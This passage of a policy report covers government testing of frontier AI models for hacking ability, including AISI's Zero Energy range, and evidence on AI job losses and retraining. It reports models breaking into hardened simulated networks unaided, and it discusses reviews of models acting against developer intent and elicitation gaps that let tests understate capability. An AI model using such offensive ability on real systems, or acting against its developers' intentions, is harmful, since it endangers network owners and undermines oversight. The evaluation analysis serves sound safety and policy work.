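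Finally, someone has to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a threshold it had written itself. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. After preliminary tests, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. This standard is cautious because it treats a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, but OpenAI can change the threshold itself.

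Evaluators can disagree about the same model. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI later saw the model break into a hardened network in every run that finished. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error gave the model a head start. Reading only Irregular's assessment would have left a government less worried about the model than reading only AISI's.

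### AISI's tests in 2026

Within eight months, AISI went from reporting the first success against a weak network to reporting repeated success against a strong one.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, older version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
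| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI built the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models received a goal and no further help. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run cost about $50. Both models carried out original security research during the test, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April.

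The setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start, although the models still had no login credentials. AISI described this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The results are therefore good evidence of what these models can do once they have a foothold in a network, but much weaker evidence that they can get one. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

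The range differed from a real organization in other ways. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The range had no cloud services, no employees and none of the forgotten old machines that most large networks contain. Some of these differences helped the models, but the absence of old machines probably made their task harder. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. State agencies that run old software should assume that the models may be able to break into their networks too.

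A model also beat the test the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use it to measure weaker models, including open-weight ones as they catch up, but not to measure how much better the next frontier model is than GPT-6.2 Astra, except in speed and cost. A government that takes five months to build each test, as AISI did with this one, will often have no test hard enough for a new model when it arrives.

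### CAISI and NIST's new platform

In its best-known published evaluation, from 2025, CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four leading American ones, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4. The American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models worse on cost and security. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission.

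This kind of evaluation helps agencies decide which model to buy and helps officials follow the competition with China. It is less useful for preparedness, because ranking seven models does not establish whether any of them could disable a hospital, and even the lowest-ranked model could be dangerous.

CAISI has also tested American models before or around their release, but its results have had less visible effect than AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. The difference may partly reflect what the companies chose to include. Outsiders have had little chance to check since June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

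In July 2026 another part of NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary testing platform. If a model's training data included the test questions, it can score too high by repeating the answers without having the skill. AITE therefore runs models in a closed environment on data they have not seen (NIST, 2026) and scores them all by the same measures. According to NIST (2026), anyone who accepts the rules can participate.

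AITE's first three uses are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video, according to NIST's *FAQs*. So far, it does not test for security risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The method could still be useful to states if NIST extended it to their work. For example, a hidden set of real but anonymized benefit claims would be a fairer test of a vendor's software than the vendor's own demonstration.

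### What METR learned from access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, examined Anthropic three times in 2026, with a different level of access each time. Its experience shows what a government tester could learn at each level.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to do AI research, working mostly from the company's documents. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded. METR could identify weak points in the argument but could not establish how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

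An October review examined a different risk, that models might act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither.

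For its November assessment, METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With less access, METR might have stopped at one of its earlier views.

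The extra access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would probably have assumed a figure well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

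The public can't check most of METR's findings about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. An outside expert can read that progress has doubled but can't examine the data to judge whether METR weighed it correctly.

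Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drives the speed-up would increase the danger by helping competitors go faster too. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker one for withholding them from officials who have a legal duty of confidentiality. California's November report recommends giving regulators unredacted findings, and thezvi has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

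If AI capabilities advance twice as fast, a threat that officials expected in a year arrives in six months, and test results go out of date in half the time.

### What testing leaves out

No range has yet included people defending the network. AISI said in the spring that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy added strong security but no defenders. Irregular's results suggest that defenders may matter a lot. On its tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. If that pattern holds, an alert security team would provide more protection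 than the Zero Energy result implies.

The tests also do not measure what real attackers could do with the models. AISI did not examine how much the models could help a skilled human, who might supply judgment that a model lacks on its own. But a criminal would have to get around the safeguards and monitoring that AISI had removed.

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. The developer may improve the model after release, and users build better software around it, so a test done before release is a poor guide to what the same product can do a year later unless someone repeats it.

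Testing a closed model and strengthening its safeguards also does nothing to reduce the risk from the open-weight models that follow it. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. This estimate is uncertain, partly because the gap between open and closed models depends on the test. The Decoder reports a wider lag on AISI's ranges than on its short tasks. AISI has also warned that its earlier comparison did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps. Early tests of closed models still help state planners forecast what anyone may soon be able to run.

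Capability tests provide even less information about jobs. If a model could complete 90% of the tasks in a paralegal's job description, law firms might cut staff, take on more cases, or change nothing until clients demanded lower fees. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while many jobs consist largely of working out what needs to be done. Tests can help a labor department choose which occupations to monitor, but the department needs data from employers to know how those occupations are changing.

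### Mandatory or voluntary testing

The process in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so companies decide whether the government sees a model before release. Supporters of mandatory testing object that officials get only as much access as companies are willing to allow. Even in METR's unusually deep assessment, Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Coverage is also uneven. AISI's Zero Energy results include only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test others. Companies have more reason to stay out if they have more to hide, and a company under commercial pressure may leave just when its models become most dangerous.

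No one has to act on the results of voluntary tests. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the government took them offline, but Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on that decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

That episode is also a reason for caution about a mandate. If the White House could already block a model with little regard to the technical evidence, a required federal test might make such a block look more legitimate. Companies may also share more with a tester that cannot punish them. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, yet it gets models before launch and finds flaws that developers acknowledge in their own documents.

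The best technical argument against mandatory testing is that it could weaken elicitation. Testers get better results when the developer provides a version without safeguards and explains how to get the most out of it. If a bad result could stop a release, the developer would have an incentive to help less, and the testers might not notice that the score was too low. A law that named particular tests would also become outdated, as Zero Energy did.

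A mandate could avoid much of this by covering access to models rather than test results. Before release, Congress could require developers to give testers a version of the model without safeguards, along with their own best scores, and let the testers choose the tasks. A penalty for concealing a known capability would discourage weak cooperation, though concealment would be difficult to prove. A separate law with its own standard of evidence could grant the power to block a release. The draft Great American AI Act is a partial step in this direction. It would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

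The evidence from 2026 favors requiring companies to give government testers access to their models. Voluntary testing has worked well when companies wanted it to, but a government can't count on their cooperation when a test result might cost them billions of dollars. The evidence for letting a test result automatically block a release is much weaker, given how much AISI and Irregular differed on the same model.

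### What a state can test for itself

The most useful thing a state can test is its own computer systems, which no outside body will routinely examine. It does not need its own AISI. AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in a cloud computing system, and one of them found a serious hidden flaw for less than £150. The whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. Staff cost far more, because they have to set up a safe copy of the system, confirm the flaws the model reports and fix them.

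A state can also test products before buying them, using its own forms, rules and languages. It can download open-weight models, run them without safeguards and use them to attack its own systems. This would show whether those systems can resist tools that any criminal can already get. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, so passing the test would not mean that a system could withstand GPT-6.2 Astra.

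States have to rely on others for information about unreleased models. The federal government controls the classified benchmarks and the voluntary agreements with developers. Britain publishes much of what AISI learns, and state security officers can read it for free. Under SB 813, private verifiers could eventually give California information from inside companies. METR already belongs to the California Cybersecurity Task Force, which gives the state access to METR's expertise but no right to the data that companies show METR in confidence.

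To use any of these sources, a state needs a few people who can read an evaluation critically. They would need to know which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how large a budget it had and who wrote the threshold. They would also have to turn the findings into tasks for other agencies. Haigh now advises organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. A state could set itself a matching target. Within 10 days of the release of a much stronger open-weight model, it would use the model to look for flaws in a copy of its unemployment benefits system, and it would fix every serious flaw within 24 hours of confirming it. These figures are only illustrative.

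## Labor statistics and early warning of job losses

Governments rely on data about workers and employers to find out whether AI is eliminating jobs. In early December 2026, most of those data were reassuring. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, the lowest rate since January 2025, although employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that first-time claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest level in more than 57 years, but it also describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labor market.

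Whether a government would notice AI-driven job loss in time depends on which figures its officials watch and how long those figures take to arrive. Unemployment claims, for example, would miss graduates who can't claim benefits because they have never held a job, and positions lost when an employer shrinks a department over years without laying anyone off.

| Instrument | When the figures arrive | What it can miss |
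| --- | --- | --- |
| Household survey, the source of the unemployment rate | Early in the following month | People who stop looking for work; changes in small states or single occupations |
| Payroll survey of employers | With the unemployment rate, then revised | Which occupations lost jobs, and why |
| Unemployment claims | Weekly; California sorts its claims by AI exposure once a month | Slower hiring, the self-employed, many young workers |
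| WARN notices, which larger employers must give before a mass layoff | About 60 days before the layoff in California | Small layoffs and jobs that employers leave unfilled |
| Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use | Every two weeks | What happens to jobs at the businesses that use AI |
| Employers' public statements of cause | Monthly counts by private firms | Cuts that employers do not announce or explain |

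### The two monthly surveys

The household survey now takes longer to detect changes in unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) told Congress in April that the survey still samples 60,000 households, as it did in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent. Over the past 15 years, the response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s. Twenty years ago, one month of data was enough to establish that a change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate was not due to chance. Now it takes two months. In today's labor force of about 170.5 million, that change is roughly 307,000 people. If AI put that many people out of work in a month, BLS would need a second month of data to rule out chance.

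The unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for work. The labor force shrank by about 1.04 million in the year to November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration, but the monthly figures do not show why people left.

The survey can also fail completely. During the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, nobody could interview households, so the country had no unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in nearly 80 years (Wallace 2025, *Unemployment rate hit a four-year high last month*).

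The payroll survey has a different weakness, which is that its first estimates are sometimes revised heavily. BLS first estimated that employers added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then cut the figure to 3,000 as more employers reported. *Stakeholders Said Jobs Report Generally Meets Their Needs* (2026), from GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that users were broadly satisfied with the two surveys but that occasional large revisions made the data less useful for timely decisions.

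### What a state could detect

State figures are much less precise than national ones. The standard error of a state's unemployment rate, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is roughly

√( p(1 − p)d / n )

where p is the unemployment rate and n is the number of labor force members in the sample. The design effect, d, allows for the fact that interviewers visit clusters of households instead of picking people independently. With p = 0.04, d = 1.5 and n = 2,000, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives the 90 percent margin, about 0.9 points. If the survey measured 4.0 percent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3.1 to 4.9 percent.

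BLS's own figures for Kentucky are almost the same. *Model-Based Error Measures on LAUS Estimates, September 2008*, a table of errors in the official state estimates, gives Kentucky's seasonally adjusted unemployment rate a standard error of 0.54 percentage points, so the margin is again 0.9 points, or about 17,900 unemployed people in either direction. The same table implies a margin of 0.4 points for Maryland and 1.1 for Louisiana. Month-to-month changes are easier to measure, but the number of unemployed people in Kentucky could still have risen by up to about 9,700 in a month without the increase being distinguishable from chance. These figures are old and only a guide to today's errors, and they already reflect BLS's use of payroll and claims data alongside the survey to make the state estimates steadier.

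Unemployment in a single occupation within one state is even harder to measure. The survey covers about one person in 2,500, so an estimate of 5,000 people is based on two people in the sample, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Notes on Using Current Population Survey (CPS) Subnational Data*. If 25,000 Kentuckians worked in customer service (an invented figure), about 10 of them would be in the sample, and the formula would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around an unemployment rate of 4 percent. The formula is unreliable for so few people, but the real uncertainty is just as large. If unemployment among these workers tripled to 12 percent, the sample would typically include one jobless person instead of none.

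Pooling data from the whole country makes the estimates much more precise. For an occupation with a million workers nationwide, the sample would include about 400, and the margin of error would fall to 2 percentage points. Federal statisticians could detect a nationwide collapse in customer service jobs long before Kentucky officials could detect one in their state with the same survey. A state that wants its own warning has to use records it already holds on everyone, and the most timely of these are unemployment claims.

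### California's claims tracker

California has gone furthest in tracking AI's effects on employment. Governor Newsom's executive order of May 21, 2026, gave state agencies 90 days to launch a dashboard of these effects, built on unemployment insurance data. They launched it on June 25.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that uses unemployment claims to follow job losses in occupations exposed to AI. People who file a claim pick their last occupation from a list, and the tracker gives that occupation two scores. One estimates how many of its tasks a language model could speed up by at least half, and the other measures how often people use Anthropic's Claude for those tasks. Occupations in the top quarter, such as software developers and customer service representatives, count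 as highly exposed.

The researchers found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2026. Highly exposed workers filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19, a rise the researchers do not consider statistically significant. But monthly claims from highly exposed workers with bachelor's degrees rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area also rose by more than half and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

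AI is only one possible cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started the rise. The researchers reasonably think the pandemic explains less of the pattern as it persists into 2026, but without knowing which employers adopted AI, they cannot separate AI's effect from that of a long slump in technology hiring.

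Hyman and colleagues tested whether their *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) could detect AI layoffs by examining claims from six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs in 2024 and 2025. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among highly exposed workers, and about 58 percent of the people affected filed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that laid-off professionals claim benefits, which many people had doubted. It is weaker evidence that the tracker can give early warning, because the researchers already knew where and when to look. If an employer laid off 2,000 exposed workers and 58 percent of them filed in the same month, they would add 1,160 claims to a statewide total of around 50,000, an increase of 2.3 percent. The three-month average changed by more than that in September, falling 4.4 percent, according to the tracker's monthly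 update.

The three-month average also delays the signal. If claims from exposed workers jumped by 30 percent in one month and stayed there, the average would rise by only 10 percent that month and take two more months to reach the full increase. Officials who want earlier warning should also watch the monthly numbers, which are noisier.

The tracker covers only people who claim unemployment benefits. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* lists groups this excludes, including gig workers, people who find new work quickly and young people who have not worked long enough to qualify. The public chart also omits claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few of them for a reliable trend.

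The May order also required a review of research on AI's effects on workers, including early signals of disruption, by August 19, according to Duane Morris (2026). It set a 180-day deadline, in mid-November, for recommendations on changing the state's layoff-notice law. Neither document appears to be public as of early December.

### Layoff notices

The legislature changed the notice law without waiting for those recommendations. California already required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so WARN notices are the only instrument in the table that can warn of a job loss before it happens. Under SB 951, which Newsom signed on September 30, employers must also disclose in the notice when AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part." From January 1, 2027, these notices must state that they are for a technology displacement and list the occupations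 affected, the tasks the employer will automate and the kind of technology involved. The state must also publish a summary every quarter, according to the National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026).

Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law keeps its old thresholds. It covers workplaces that have had at least 75 employees in the past year, and mass layoffs of 50 or more. A company does not have to file a notice if it dismisses 45 people or stops replacing people who leave. The law also gives no guidance on when automation is a "substantial" cause, according to the National Law Review's *New California Laws Regulate Employers’ Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026). If a bank closes a call center because of falling demand and uses a chatbot for the remaining calls, it could argue either that automation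 was a substantial cause or that it was not.

New York's experience suggests that many employers will choose the answer that attracts less attention. In March 2025 the state began asking employers on its WARN form whether automation had contributed to a layoff, and none said yes in the months that followed. AI may have caused no large layoffs in New York, but employers were already blaming it for job cuts in public statements elsewhere, where it can make a cut look like progress to investors. They have no such incentive to mention AI on a regulator's form. California's version will be more useful if the state compares the notices with what the same companies tell their shareholders.

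### How many layoffs employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that US employers attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October 2026, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026). At these rates, employers attribute about 0.3 percent of layoffs to AI.

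The count could be too low because it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that disappear when someone retires, or too high because it includes announced cuts that may never happen, as International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) explains. Goldman also models how much AI reduces overall employment in affected industries, and estimated the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026). That is about twice the announced rate but still small relative to the US labor market.

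Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI swing too widely to serve as an early warning. In a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's actual effect on jobs did not change that much between those months. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and the reasons executives give for layoffs change with the news.

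Surveys that ask many employers the same question avoid some of this. On December 1 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, including the United States. Among firms that use AI, 11 percent had cut staff in the past year and 39 percent had added staff, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Among firms that do not use AI, 12 percent had cut staff. Only 9 percent of the AI-using firms that cut staff said AI played a major role. The comparison is reassuring but not conclusive, because growing firms may be more likely to buy AI. The percentages also count firms rather than jobs, so one large employer's cuts could outweigh hiring at dozens of small ones.

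The Census Bureau's survey measures how widely businesses use AI. According to Goldman's reading of the survey, 25 percent of US business establishments use it. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover every business function, so the new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. If AI use is rising quickly in an industry where jobs are falling, officials have a reason to look closer, but the two trends alone don't show that AI is causing the losses.

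Even starting from today's low count, a large rise in job losses from AI could also be hard to see. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace about 15 million US workers over ten years, or around 9 percent of the workforce, according to International Business Times UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Spread evenly, that is 125,000 people a month, 25 times the rate that employers now acknowledge. Even if all of them were laid off, monthly layoffs would rise by only about 8 percent. Goldman warns that the losses may instead be concentrated in a recession, when firms look for savings. Officials would then have to separate the effect of AI from the recession's other effects.

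### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment is for workers early in their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used payroll records from ADP to track employment by age and occupation. Its first version found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found a similar fall in junior staff at firms that adopted AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer of them.

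Other researchers find no such effect in broader data. Hyman and colleagues cite a Yale Budget Lab study that found no significant trend in the AI exposure of unemployed Americans, and a study of Danish administrative records in which firms that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment. The end of the pandemic hiring boom also complicates the payroll studies, because it hit many of the same technology jobs in the same years.

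These results conflict less than they seem to. If a firm hires three junior analysts instead of five, the two who miss out may take other work or stay in school, and so not count as unemployed. The lost jobs would then appear in a payroll study but not in an unemployment study. The California tracker has the same limitation. It showed no disproportionate rise in claims among young workers in exposed occupations, which its designers find unsurprising because young people claim less often.

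Newer evidence supports a real but limited effect of AI on employment. Among employers in the OECD survey that attributed staff cuts partly or wholly to AI, 47 percent said inexperienced workers had suffered more, while 9 percent said experienced workers had. The employers that reported greater harm to inexperienced workers were only 1.7 percent of all firms using AI. Goldman's September analysis of the United States, Canada and France found that for each additional 10 percent of an occupation that AI can affect, the occupation's annual employment growth is about 0.1 percentage points lower. US call-center employment, however, was 39 percent below its trend.

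The studies together make it likely that entry-level hiring has weakened in some exposed fields and that AI is part of the reason, but they do not establish how large a part. Unemployment claims give poor early warning because they cover the group with the clearest signs of harm less well than any other. A state could fill much of this gap by using the wage reports that employers already file for unemployment insurance to count how many people under 25 each industry newly hires.

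### Proposals for better data

The most straightforward repair is to the household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau want to let people answer online, and to run a trial survey of 45,000 households alongside the existing one for about 18 months to check that the new method doesn't distort the results. In the third year they would add the extra households to the official sample. BLS estimates that the plan would cost about $60 million a year. If Congress funded it in 2027, the larger sample would be in place around 2029. That is a long wait, but the larger sample would help in any kind of downturn.

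BLS has also published categories that group occupations by AI exposure, and California plans to combine measures like these with its own employment data. A state bill, AB 2545, would set up a project in the Employment Development Department, advised by a 13-member panel, to assess what data the state needs on AI and workers, according to the California Legislature.

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, along with jobs they had decided not to fill because of AI. Reporting the unfilled jobs matters more, because no existing data source records those decisions. It would also be harder to enforce, because a company could claim that it never planned to hire.

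Warner and Mike Rounds have also proposed an Economy of the Future Commission, with ten members of Congress and outside experts whom they would appoint. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reports that the commission would publish a forecast of labor changes within seven months of the law's enactment and recommendations within 13 months. It would also cover energy, supply chains and cloud computing. The commission could help Congress agree on what to do, but it would not collect monthly data, so it could not replace an early warning system.

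### Acting before the statistics move

The case for acting early rests on these delays. By the time a shock shows up in the unemployment rate, people have already missed rent, and some remedies take years to build. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the commission bill, argues that lawmakers must act before advanced AI threatens Americans' economic security. Goldman's warning about recessions also supports acting early, because a government would struggle to set up new programs while its revenue was falling.

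The case for waiting is that unemployment was 4.0 percent after nearly four years of alarm about AI. Job openings reached their highest level in more than two years in October 2026, many of them in white-collar fields, and Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, said that this was no AI "Jobspocalypse." Michael Bernick, who used to run California's employment department, interprets the state's October job gains similarly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California adds 47,000 jobs in October dropping unemployment rate to lowest* (2026). Acting on a false signal can also waste money. If California had treated the 2023 rise in Bay Area claims as the start of AI displacement, it might have spent heavily on retraining software developers for new careers when many of them were caught in an ordinary technology slump. Hyman calls the tracker's findings an early signal,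 not a call for a particular policy, according to Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026).

Officials who watch enough numbers will get some false alarms. The tracker covers 14 regions and 20 industries, so checking every industry in every region would mean watching 280 series. With a 90 percent margin, about 14 of them would look alarmingly high each month by chance. Requiring two high months in a row would cut that to about one if the months were independent, but they are not, so there would be somewhat more.

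Governments should match each measure to the strength of the evidence that AI is taking jobs. Work that would be useful in any recession, such as testing benefit payment systems and drafting emergency laws, can begin without proof that AI is the cause. Large spending on programs for displaced workers should depend on a trigger that officials set in advance, so that they don't have to debate what counts as a crisis after it has begun.

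For example, a state could decide that if claims from highly exposed occupations exceed their seasonal norm by 15 percent for two months in a row, the labor department will add claims staff and the governor will ask the legislature for money. Since the tracker's figures come out about two weeks after the month ends, the state would know the threshold had been met roughly 11 weeks after the first layoffs. Regular benefits in California last up to 26 weeks, so the state would have about 15 weeks to act before the first of those workers used up their benefits.

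## Trials of retraining, wage insurance and cash support

A state that learns of AI layoffs early still has to decide how to help the people who lose work. The best evidence on what works comes from randomized trials, which use a lottery to decide which applicants enter a program. The lottery makes the applicants admitted and those turned away alike at the start, so a later difference in their earnings must come from the program or from chance. Without a lottery, economists look for something close to one, such as an age limit that admits 50-year-olds and excludes 49-year-olds.

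| Support | Who took part | Comparison group | Effect | Cost per person | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal job counseling | Job seekers in 28 areas | Lottery; basic services only | Earnings up 7 to 20 percent | Less than the extra taxes it brought in | 30 to 36 months |
| Federal training money | The same job seekers | Lottery; counseling but no training money | No clear gain | More than it returned in that time | 30 to 36 months |
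| WorkAdvance | 2,564 low-income adults, four providers | Lottery | $2,716 more in 2018 (11 percent) | $4,459 to $7,527, net | 5 to 7 years |
| Per Scholas, second trial | 700 adults in the Bronx | Lottery | About $42,000 more over the period (16 percent) | About $8,000 | 10 years |
| Project QUEST | 410 low-income adults in San Antonio | Lottery | About $6,000 more a year in years 9 to 14 | $14,400 or $16,244, by different estimates | 14 years |
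| Trade Adjustment Assistance (Hyman) | About 300,000 laid-off workers | Similar workers with stricter investigators | About $50,000 more over the period | About $50,000 for two full years | 10 years |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (Schochet and colleagues) | Workers laid off in 2005–06 | Matched unemployment claimants | Small | As above | 4 years |
| Wage insurance | Older workers who lost jobs to trade | Workers just under the age limit | Faster return to work, higher total earnings | Paid for itself | About 4 years |
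| Guaranteed income | 3,000 low-income adults in two states | Lottery; $50 a month | Slightly less work | $36,000 | 3 years |

### Federal job counseling and training

The largest trial tested the programs that many laid-off Americans would turn to first. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* covers people who enrolled between November 2011 and April 2013, when unemployment was around 8 percent. About a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. A lottery divided them into three groups. The first could use only the basic services open to everyone at a job center, the second could also get help from staff, and the third could get federal money for training as well.

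Staff help raised earnings by about $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys, but by only $3,300 over 36 months according to government employment records. The records omit self-employment, but they cover the whole sample and don't depend on anyone's memory, so the lower figure is safer. Even at that figure, society gained about $3,000 per person after costs. The extra help was modest, averaging 27 more minutes of one-to-one assistance per person than the basic group received. Counselors may also have steered people toward better courses, since their clients were more likely to earn a credential even though the program was not paying for their training.

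Offering training money on top of staff help made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence against training itself, because many people found courses without the money. Half of those offered it enrolled in training, compared with 41 percent of those offered only staff help. The effect of an offer on a group's average earnings is roughly

extra share who train × effect of training on each trainee

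If training raised a trainee's earnings by $5,000 a year, the offer would raise the group's average by 0.09 × $5,000 = $450 a year, or $1,125 over 30 months. In the study's survey data, even a $3,400 difference between two of the groups was not statistically significant.

The results do count against spending more on the same courses. Only 41 percent of people in the training-money group who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it. Trainees also gave up earnings while they studied, and on average had not made up the loss within three years.

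### Training for a particular industry

Sector programs pick an industry that is hiring, plan courses with its employers, screen applicants and help graduates find jobs. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2020) reports on WorkAdvance, which tried this approach at four providers. By 2018, the people offered a place were no more likely than the control group to have a job, but they earned more.

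About 60 percent of that gain came from one provider, Per Scholas, which trains people for information technology jobs. It raised 2018 earnings by $6,281. The estimated gains at the other three providers ranged from $787 to $2,849, and none was statistically significant. Schaberg and Greenberg calculate that benefits exceeded costs at all four sites, but at St. Nicks Alliance in Brooklyn this depends on projecting the gains out to ten years. Over the 63 months observed, costs to society there exceeded benefits by about $3,300 per participant.

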